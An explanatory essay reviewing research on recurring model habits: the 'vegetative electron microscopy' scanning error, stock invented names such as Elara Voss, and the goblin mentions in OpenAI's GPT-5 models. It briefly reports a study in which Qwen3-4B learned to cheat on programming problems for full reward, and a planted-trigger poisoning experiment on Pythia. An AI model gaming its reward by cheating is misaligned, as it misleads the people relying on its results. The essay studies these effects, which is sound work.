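In "vegetative electron microscopy", the mistake is in the probability the model gives to one word following another. The model can read and copy each of the three words without trouble, because they all occur in plenty of sensible text. A glitch token, by contrast, causes errors because the model has learned too little about the token itself.

The methods for finding glitch tokens would therefore miss this phrase. Its tokens have well-trained vectors, and a model that repeats the phrase correctly passes the repetition test. Splitting the words into smaller tokens would not remove the association between them. A new vocabulary has not helped either. ChatGPT stopped failing on " petertodd" when OpenAI apparently changed its tokenizer, but GPT-4o, which has an even newer vocabulary, completes the snippets with the nonsense phrase.

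Removing duplicates from the training text can create a glitch token by leaving a token with too few examples, but it makes a model less likely to memorise a faulty passage. Carlini and colleagues caution that it does not prevent memorisation entirely, because models recall some passages that appear only a few times.

### Did models put the phrase into the papers?

Magazinov suggested to Retraction Watch that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and written it into a text, which a network of fraudsters then plagiarised in further papers. The completion test supports the first step of this theory, that models learned the phrase, but gives no evidence that authors got it from them. Freethink nevertheless presents the test as apparent proof of the theory.

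The dates suggest that the phrase didn't originate with a language model. The 2017 and 2019 papers appeared before GPT-3 existed. The ibuprofen paper came out before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, although its authors could have used GPT-3 or another tool.

A mistranslation explains the early papers better. It accounts for the many Iranian authors, and if they had confused the two Farsi words, the correct phrase would be "scanning electron microscopy", which is the correction MDPI made. Copying can explain some of the rest. *Agricultural wastes* by Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues, which Elsevier defended, is a review article. It summarises other people's experiments, so the phrase may come from an earlier paper it describes.

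Snoswell and colleagues point out that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, when authors began to use language models widely. But 22 papers is very few if widely used models regularly produce the phrase. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to the database PubMed in 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. If 1% of those papers mentioned scanning electron microscopy and models got the name wrong in one case out of ten, there would be 200 new examples a year, minus those that authors and editors noticed.

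The completion test is also weak evidence of what models write in ordinary use. Snoswell and colleagues prompted the models with the text that contains the error, and Carlini and colleagues' results show how strongly recall depends on such a prompt. An author writing about waste water would not prompt a model with a 1950s page on bacterial spores. In typical methods sections, the model has seen "scanning electron microscopy" far more often than the nonsense phrase.

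A more relevant test would have models write or translate descriptions of experiments and count how often the phrase appears. The test should include Farsi text with the correct word and with the misplaced dot. Models may also have helped the phrase spread by leaving it in when authors asked them to improve a draft. A model trained on published papers that contain the phrase may be less likely to correct it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

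The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles every week for suspicious wording, now searches for the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues describe a match as a warning sign of possible AI-generated content, but given the dates, it is better evidence of mistranslation or copying.

### Can the phrase be removed?

Because the error persists in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, Snoswell and colleagues suggest that it may now be "permanently embedded" in AI systems. The test cannot establish that, because a model trained from scratch has to learn the phrase again. If it does, the faulty pages are probably still in the training text, which developers can change.

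Training can also weaken what a model has already learned. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger slowly became less effective. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the training text, but they could not explain why. A nonsense phrase might fade similarly if a developer removed its sources from the training text, though a model learns a planted trigger and a scanning error under quite different conditions.

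New copies of the phrase may keep appearing in the meantime. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that future training sets will increasingly contain text written by models. Errors, including the invented names that models have already put into academic papers, could then pass from a model into a paper and from there into the next model. Even without models, people's copying may be enough to keep "vegetative electron microscopy" appearing in new papers.

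The simplest remedy is to filter out every page containing the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove legitimate references such as their own article. It would remove Retraction Watch's report too, and any correction notice that quotes the original wording. A model trained on the remaining pages would be less likely to produce the phrase, but it would never have seen the phrase described as a mistake. If an author then submitted a draft containing the phrase, the model would have to infer the error from the separate words.

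A more precise repair would be to rescan the two old papers with software that recognises columns, and replace the faulty text wherever it occurs. Developers could also delete only the sentences that present the phrase as a real technique, and keep those that discuss the phrase itself. Both methods work only if someone has noticed the error. Shing-hon Lau, who manages an AI security team at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that a similar persistent error in computer code could be a security hole, which a model would then copy into the programs it helps to write.

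The publicity has made the original test harder to interpret. Newer models were probably trained on articles that quote the phrase and explain where it came from. Such a model might complete a snippet with "vegetative electron microscopy" but still describe the phrase as a scanning error when asked about it. Anyone repeating the test on current models would therefore also need to ask them what the phrase means and check whether they use it in their own writing.

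## Why models invent the same names and stories

Models complete the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" when the prompt contains the text around the error, but they produce some invented names without such a prompt. If a user asks for a science-fiction heroine, many models supply "Elara Voss". "Elias Thorne" is usually a lighthouse keeper or a clockmaker. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appear as scientists, thriller heroes and satisfied customers.

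In 2025 the newsletter writer Max Read counted 62 books on Amazon by an "Elara Voss", including romances, word-search books and a guide to Kraków. He found nobody in the United States with that name, and no use of it before 2023. The name Elias Thorne became known later. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), the software engineer Daniel May found that people began searching Google for it only in late 2025.

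A single story about a woman named Elara contains no error. The anomaly becomes visible only when someone compares many stories.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University made such a comparison in May 2026, as 404 Media reported. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five prompts, and found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor) and "lighthouse".

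The table shows how often some of these words occur per million words of text. The last column covers 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum.

| Word | Four models together | Model with the highest rate | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5,318 | GPT-5.4 Mini, 10,718 | 2.82 |
| lighthouse | 3,073 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 9,012 | 2.95 |
| Elias | 2,483 | Gemini Flash-Lite, 10,752 | 1.25 |
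| Elara | 1,249 | Olmo 7B Think, 6,626 | 0.03 |
| clockmaker | 111 | Gemini Flash-Lite, 258 | 0.13 |
| librarian | 70 | Olmo 7B Think, 304 | 4.49 |

At most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contain any of the 11 words. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Reddit writers answered thousands of different prompts and the models answered only five. But that can't plausibly explain why "Elara" is about 40,000 times as common in the models' stories.

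The share of stories that contain at least one of the words is similar across models, but each model favours different words. Gemini strongly favours Elias, GPT favours Mara and Olmo favours Elara. Claude Haiku rarely uses any of the three names but writes about lighthouses more than the others do. All four are small models, so larger ones from the same developers may favour other words.

Hamilton and Mimno also report that the words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining text but occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. But even in post-training data, lighthouse stories are rare compared with other stories, many of which feature copyrighted characters or adult content.

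The study traces the words to preference data but does not claim that they are common there. If models simply reproduced the most common kind of story in that data, they would write about well-known fictional characters. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when a powerful training method amplifies it.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno identified 3,053 source stories, all in the post-training data of one open model. Finding these stories doesn't prove that they cause the pattern, because preference training should do little to make a name more common if it appears equally often in the better and the worse answers. The most direct test would be to repeat the model's post-training without these stories.

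Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran a larger study of names, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. For each story, the model received five things, as words or pictures, and had to include them in a fixed order. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. On average, a model's most frequent name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters.

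None of the models' five most frequent names in English, Spanish or German was among the top five in official name registers. In French, the only overlap was Leo, which made up 16.6% of the characters but 0.7% of births. Models that reasoned before writing showed no more variety. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, other names became frequent instead, such as "Hemlock" in Google's Gemma. The models therefore have a general tendency to settle on a few names, in addition to whatever makes them choose Elara.

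### How preference training narrows choice

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain how training can amplify a small preference. They argue that people who rate answers favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. In their formula, the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* has two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

The first part is the answer's real quality. In the second, π_ref is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference training, and α is the strength of the raters' bias towards familiar text.

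To test for this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from a public dataset and used two base models to calculate how probable each answer was. Raters tended to consider the more probable answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

Preference training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best compromise is

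π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Inserting the formula for the reward turns the typicality term into a power of the original probability:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and does not affect their relative probabilities. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its old one raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text. Names are a good example, because calling the heroine Mara instead of Elara usually makes a story no better or worse.

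Suppose a model originally picks Elara 20% of the time, Mara 10% of the time, and each of 70 other names 1% of the time. The table shows the result at different powers.

| Name | Original | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 20% | 70.2% | 88.2% |
| Mara | 10% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| 70 other names together | 70% | 12.3% | 0.8% |

Elara starts out twice as likely as Mara, but at power 3 it is eight times as likely, because 2³ is 8. The 70 other names, which together made up most of the choices, almost disappear.

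A power of 3 requires α to be twice β. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured α using the probability of each token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their values can't be used directly to calculate the power for a real model. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show its size.

They also measured the variety of poems from one model family, Tulu 3, after each stage of training. Their score, 100% minus the average similarity between poems, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage removed about half of the remaining variety, so preference training caused only part of the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also increase variety, depending on the model and the data.

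The narrowing affects plots as well as names. In one of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' examples, a model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". In all three stories shown, Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Asking for several answers along with their probabilities brought much of the variety back, which shows that the model can still produce other stories.

Typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation. It raises probabilities to a power, which makes the most likely name more dominant but never changes the order. If a base model used names as often as they occur in ordinary text, preference training would produce stories about Sarah and John. Something else must first make Elara or Elias a leading choice for stories.

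Supervised fine-tuning could make one name more likely than others before preference training, which normally starts from the fine-tuned model. A few thousand stories with similar names might be enough, and preference training would then increase the difference. This fits Hamilton and Mimno's conclusion, although they found the words in preference data, which could also make the names more likely directly.

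### A name that passed from one model to others

Names can also spread through training text that other models wrote. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) traced a name from the model that invented it to the models that learned it.

They were developing a method to discover what someone has taught a model through fine-tuning. Their test models had learned false facts about five subjects, such as baking and Roman concrete, from documents written by Claude Sonnet. The method does not use the models' weights. It runs the fine-tuned model and the original side by side on the same text and combines their probabilities for each possible next token:

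score = (1 + β) ln p_tuned − β ln p_original

Here β controls how strongly the method exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. It is unrelated to the β in the previous formulas. The researchers usually set β = 1, which makes each token's new probability proportional to p_tuned² / p_original.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "the" a probability of 40% and "Elena" 10%, while the original gives them 40% and 0.1%. The result is 0.4 for "the" and 10 for "Elena", which makes "Elena" 25 times as likely as "the". The fine-tuned model alone would pick "the" four times as often as "Elena". To keep out nonsense, the method considers only tokens whose probability in the fine-tuned model is at least a tenth of the top token's.

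The researchers left out the markers that normally separate a user's question from the answer, and gave the models either an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". The models produced many of the false facts they had learned. They also kept producing a character called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one set of texts and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another.

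| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Recovered texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Claude had used the same invented expert for unrelated subjects, and models from Google, Meta and Alibaba learned her name along with the facts. The method used to recover text from these models exaggerates what fine-tuning changed, so they would name her less often in normal use. For baking, she appears in almost none of the training documents but in half of the recovered texts, so how often a name occurs in the training data is an unreliable guide to how often this method recovers it.

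The same thing can happen outside such experiments. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual safety-training data made from templates with name slots. Of the 108,579 names a model filled in, Elena was the most frequent, at 2.7%, and Elara and Kaelen were both in the top 15. The paper describes this repetition as unlikely to affect safety, which is plausible. But training on this data would expose a model to Elara far more often than training on stories written by people.

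### Names that occur together

Brzozowski found other recurring characters by searching the web for Elena Rodriguez. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung reported in *The Ghost Couple* that models also tend to reuse certain combinations of names. They wrote 30 requests for a single fictional expert and 30 for a pair, and tested them on models from three companies.

The most common names differed by company. Claude models most often used Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, sometimes with Amara Okafor. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of answers and often paired him with Lena Petrova. OpenAI's models most often used Elara Voss, in up to 23% of answers, but did not regularly pair her with another character.

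The table shows the results for nine versions of Claude in order of release.

| Version | Vasquez as single expert | Vasquez in a pair | Chen in a pair | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
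| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Brzozowski and Chung write that the two names occur together far more often than chance would predict. For Sonnet 4, the model with the highest rate, the evidence is weaker than that. If the names were independent, they would appear together in 18% of its answers (60% × 30%). They actually appeared together in 23%, a difference of one or two answers out of 30. Across all nine versions, they appeared together in about 26 answers, compared with about 13 expected by chance. That supports a real link, although some requests may have produced more full names than others.

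Sonnet 4's answers to the two sets of requests are better evidence. The model never used the name Marcus Chen when asked for one expert, but used it in 30% of its pairs. The name seems to be its standard choice for a second character.

Brzozowski and Chung interpret the decline across versions as active suppression by Anthropic. The pair of names became rare, but the decline was uneven, and the 2025 release Opus 4.5 used Elena Vasquez as a single expert as often as Opus 4 had. New training data could also have made the names less common without anyone intending it. Each result is based on only 30 requests, so one answer changes it by more than three percentage points.

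Brzozowski and Chung's requests also covered mainly scientists and other scholars, and Sonnet 4.5 never used the name "Marcus Chen" for a single expert in their test. In *AI Names* (2026), Jochen Voss asked the same model for a character's name 100 times for each of several roles. For a software developer, it answered "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. A name can therefore seem to have disappeared when it has only become tied to a different role.

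Voss's other results show how much repetition varies with the request. The model named every woman living in York Eleanor, but gave them 15 different surnames. For a plumber, the most frequent full name came up only 17 times. One of the most common surnames it gave spaceship pilots was Voss, which first made him suspect that the model had access to his name.

### From stories to academic records

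Brzozowski and Chung also found the names on websites, as those of supposed volcano experts, philosophy teachers and therapists. Some of their portraits were stock photographs. A web-design template uses the name Elena Vasquez in its sample customer reviews, so anyone who leaves the reviews in place spreads the name without using a language model.

The researchers searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and found 1,655 records of papers from two journals that appear to be fake. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but according to registration logs, nearly all of them received their identifiers in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

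The researchers searched for the journals' names, not hers, so the search was not biased towards her. Liam Chen came second with 74 papers, and no model they tested favours that name. Whoever produced the records therefore also used names from other sources, or from requests the researchers did not try.

On ResearchGate, a website where academics share papers, combinations of six surnames that the models favour rose sharply from December 2025 and appeared on 62 pages in April 2026. Combinations of six similar surnames, such as Ramirez instead of Vasquez, stayed at 2 to 11 pages a month. Names associated with all three companies increased at the same time, which suggests a general wave of fake papers more than the release of any one model.

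Brzozowski and Chung hope to use the names to identify which model wrote a text, and when. In 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026), Brzozowski warns that this may not work for long. The names are now all over the internet, where every developer collects training text.

### Where the names come from

The oldest proposed source is pretraining text about games and science fiction. Read points to Lilian Voss, a character in the video game *World of Warcraft*, and Elara Dorne, from a *Star Wars* game. Both games have long fan-written wikis. Brzozowski and Chung cite Guillaume Laforge, who counted "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science-fiction books. Such sources could supply the parts of a name, but they don't explain why models combine "Elara" with "Voss", or why they produce these names rather than thousands of others in the same texts.

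Learning from other models' output better explains how a name could reach several companies. Dr. Elena Rodriguez shows that this can happen, and such copying would help explain why models from Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute all favour Elara. But it can't explain why the first model preferred the name. It would also produce more agreement than Brzozowski and Chung found, since each company's models had their own favourite experts. Copying probably spreads some names, while each company's own data and training determine which of them dominate.

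Avoiding copyrighted characters could also lead models to repeat the same names and stories. Developers discourage models from writing adult content or using other people's characters, and Hamilton and Mimno found both in many of the post-training stories. Suppose 94% of the stories a model has learned contain such material, 1% are about lighthouses and 5% are about other subjects. If the model avoids the 94%, the share of lighthouse stories rises from 1% to about 17%, and preference training could then raise it further.

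These percentages are invented, and little direct evidence supports the explanation. The explanation also doesn't fit Voss's results, because thousands of ordinary names for a software developer would raise no copyright problem, yet the model chose Marcus Chen every time. Researchers could test the idea by comparing a model's stories before and after the training that discourages such content.

None of these explanations for the names accounts for all the similarity between stories. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 continued a short story by Franz Kafka 100 times, repeating plot elements and often mentioning a bakery. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), researchers gave models the same Reddit prompts that people had answered, and asked annotators which of two stories was closer to a third. Using the same prompts avoids the mismatch that affects Hamilton and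 Mimno's comparison with Reddit. The models' stories were still much more alike than the human ones, regardless of model size or post-training.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that models' stories became even more similar when prompts no longer specified what to include. An open request such as "tell me a story" leaves every choice to the model, so its habits show most clearly. A habit can also spread beyond the setting in which a model learned it. OpenAI found that rewarding one style of writing led to mentions of goblins in unrelated answers.

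## How a training reward made OpenAI's models mention goblins

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add those words to the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI said the increases did not seem alarming at the time, and that a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

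With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger increase. OpenAI investigated again and published its account on 29 April 2026.

### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which gives the model an extra system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). The prompt for "Nerdy" described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other ChatGPT responses.

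OpenAI argues that the mentions would be spread more evenly if the model were only following an internet trend. That is reasonable, but their uneven spread doesn't show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce more whimsical metaphors in any model, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

Comparing two models within the same personality avoids much of this problem. An OpenAI chart shows how mentions of goblins changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

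| Personality | Change in mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Decrease | Below 1 |

A fortyfold increase within one personality probably means the model changed, unless OpenAI rewrote that personality's prompt. The habit grew most in the more playful personalities and not at all in the two most businesslike ones.

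### What the rollouts show

OpenAI suspected that training models to adopt a personality was amplifying the habit. The model writes several answers to each problem during this training, so staff used Codex to compare the answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to answers with a creature word than to other answers to the same problem.

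The answers responded to the same problems, so the difference can't be due to fantasy questions that lead to both goblins and high scores. But an answer with a goblin metaphor is probably playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the scorer may have been rewarding that rather than the words themselves. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test.

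Either way, training would make the word more common, but the difference matters for the repair. If the scorer gave higher scores to whimsy in general, the model could still overuse other creatures after one was suppressed. OpenAI did find several overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The 76.2% is also hard to judge without the number of datasets. It could mean 16 out of 21, for example. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, the reward would score the creature words higher in at least 16 of 21 by chance about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if staff examined only this reward signal, but weaker if they examined dozens and picked out the most striking. OpenAI gives neither the number of signals examined nor the size of the difference in scores.

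### From one personality to the others

The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain why goblins appeared in other answers. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to other answers. This is plausible because the same weights produce every answer.

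The parallel rise is only a correlation. Another reward, or example answers that often mentioned goblins, could have increased the mentions in both groups. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still became more common in ordinary answers.

The parallel rise also seems inconsistent with the released models' figures, in which mentions grew fortyfold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in the default personality. The two comparisons measure different things, since one follows samples during training and the other compares how people used two products. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

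Independent experiments show that such a habit can spread to other system prompts, but doesn't always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin. They trained each version of a model with a different system prompt, one of which was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. When they trained with that sentence, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts, so the habit mostly stayed with the training prompt. When they trained Qwen3-4B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others.

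First training the model on the same habit without a system prompt changed the result. The table shows averages for three system prompts, with and without this first stage.

| Training | Goblins with the chosen prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only, no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only, chosen prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

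Training with one particular prompt raised the rate of the habit with other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0% in a model that already had it, but barely affected answers with other prompts in a model that didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a default persona that influences their behaviour under every prompt, and that a habit spreads when training changes this persona.

OpenAI's models would match the second case if GPT-5.1 was already mentioning goblins in ordinary answers. But the published 175% increase covers ChatGPT as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the early increase came from Nerdy.

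The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but in OpenAI's account, the habit began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, in which Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could earn full marks by cheating. The model cheated in 49.8% of answers with the prompt used in training and in 41.8% to 54.7% with three other prompts, one of which told it not to cheat. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread to other prompts, although a prompt about expert programming is probably closer to the default assistant than one about a nerdy mentor is.

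### The loop from reward to training data

OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to grow over successive rounds of training:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in new rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

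The fourth step can spread the word beyond the Nerdy prompt. If a playful answer enters the fine-tuning data without that prompt, the model learns to write that way without being asked. OpenAI doesn't say whether its data contained such examples.

A small advantage is enough to drive the loop. The odds of a word are the share of answers that contain it divided by the share that don't. Suppose that answers with the word score Δ higher than similar answers without it, and that β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. By the same formula that makes "Elara" more dominant among names, one round of training gives

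new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

If Δ is 0.04 and β is 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the word appearing by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the word initially appears in 1% of answers, its odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. After five rounds, each starting with the model from the previous one, the odds are about 1.5⁵ = 7.59 times as high, or 0.0767. The word then appears in about 7% of answers (0.0767/1.0767).

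| Rounds | Share of answers with the word |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% |

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the share of answers that contain "goblin". Such a habit is easy to miss because nobody is likely to notice that a word has gone from 1% of answers to 1.5%. Removing the reward after the fifth round would stop the growth but not bring the share back to 1%, because the model would still have the habit and the example answers would still contain the word.

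The main evidence for the last two steps is that OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not report how many there were, how many were about actual goblins, or how many came from earlier models' rollouts. A direct test would be to compare the same model fine-tuned with and without these examples.

The loop also doesn't explain how the habit began, because its second step assumes that some answers already contain the word. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger, found "goblin" in a ChatGPT conversation from 27 March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The conversation no longer loads, but the blogger thinks the model was GPT-4o and compares the style to jokes on the social network Tumblr, whose users call themselves goblins. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. A single conversation can't establish when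 the habit began, but it shows that the word could appear well before the increase OpenAI measured.

### An ordinary word used too often

The models have learned the word "goblin" well, unlike " SolidGoldMagikarp", so methods for finding and repairing glitch tokens would not help. The habit also differs from "vegetative electron microscopy" because it did not require a mistake in the pretraining text. Programmers have long joked about creatures, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome that collects the characters a user types. A model that picks up this kind of joke has learned something true about how people write. The reward then made the model repeat the joke far more often than people do, and answers containing it became training data.

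This makes the training data harder to clean. A developer can delete a false technical term wherever a text presents it as real, but a sentence that mentions goblins may be legitimate. Removing every such sentence would also remove fairy tales and descriptions of games. OpenAI had to make this distinction when it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### The repairs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the personality disappeared, but the drop does not confirm that the reward had caused them. Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions, so withdrawing its prompt should have cut the total by about that much even if the model had not changed.

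GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. The habit must have been part of the model's general behaviour. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause. The loop could explain the habit, but so could direct transfer from the Nerdy reward or another cause that OpenAI missed.

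Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt not to mention goblins, gremlins, trolls, ogres, raccoons, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. The passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* also instructs the model to match its tone to its personality.

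The public learned of the ban in late April, when OpenAI released the latest code for Codex. OpenAI then published a command for users who wanted to remove the ban. The command copies the instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the remaining lines.

Critics concentrated on this instruction. Jeremy Laird, writing in *PC Gamer*, called it a "band aid solution". eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that Andy Berman, the head of Runlayer, wrote that the behaviour had leaked across every personality and that OpenAI's fix was a system prompt. Berman overstates this, because mentions fell in two personalities and OpenAI had also changed the reward and the data. But an instruction does leave the habit in the model, and the command to restore the goblins would have no effect if the habit were gone.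 The instruction was a quick way to hide the problem in GPT-5.5, whose training had begun too early for the other repairs.

### Tests by outsiders

The best independent support for the increase comes from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Its operators plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and said the chart confirmed the reports. Arena's users saw GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's ban. The chart can't show what caused the increase.

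*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Arena's statement, describes a small test that found almost nothing. Its author asked five models to name a creature starting with G and their favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n". Each model answered each question ten times, with and without the Codex instructions. The table shows how many of the ten answers were "goblin".

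| Model | Creature | Creature, with Codex instructions | Favourite word | Favourite word, with Codex instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author also asked the models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without the Codex instructions, only 2 of 50 answers mentioned goblins, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1. The author took all this as evidence that training on human feedback had not caused the habit, and leaned towards the explanation that it came from a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

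The test was poorly suited to the habit OpenAI describes, because the goblins appeared in metaphors and the test allowed only one-word answers. The samples were also small. If 1% of a model's answers contain a word, ten answers will all lack it about 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" most often and GPT-5.5 never chose it, the reverse of the trend in ordinary use. Naming a goblin on request and using one as a metaphor therefore seem to be separate tendencies.

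Before OpenAI published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. The test's author later added a note that Alexander seemed to be right. OpenAI's account supports him on the role of the reward, but OpenAI does not say whether people or another model gave the scores.

All the evidence linking the reward to the goblin mentions comes from OpenAI's own summary. Outsiders can't verify that link, or check whether another reward had a similar effect, because the company has not released the rollouts, the scores, the scoring instructions or the fine-tuning data.

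### Later models

GPT-6 should be a better test of the repairs than GPT-5.5, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often it mentions goblins. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and user reports on models available by 1 October 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, they cite a complaint about dense prose and a Chinese review that found repeated explanations in one task, but nothing about goblins. They also found few comparable measurements for any of the newest models.

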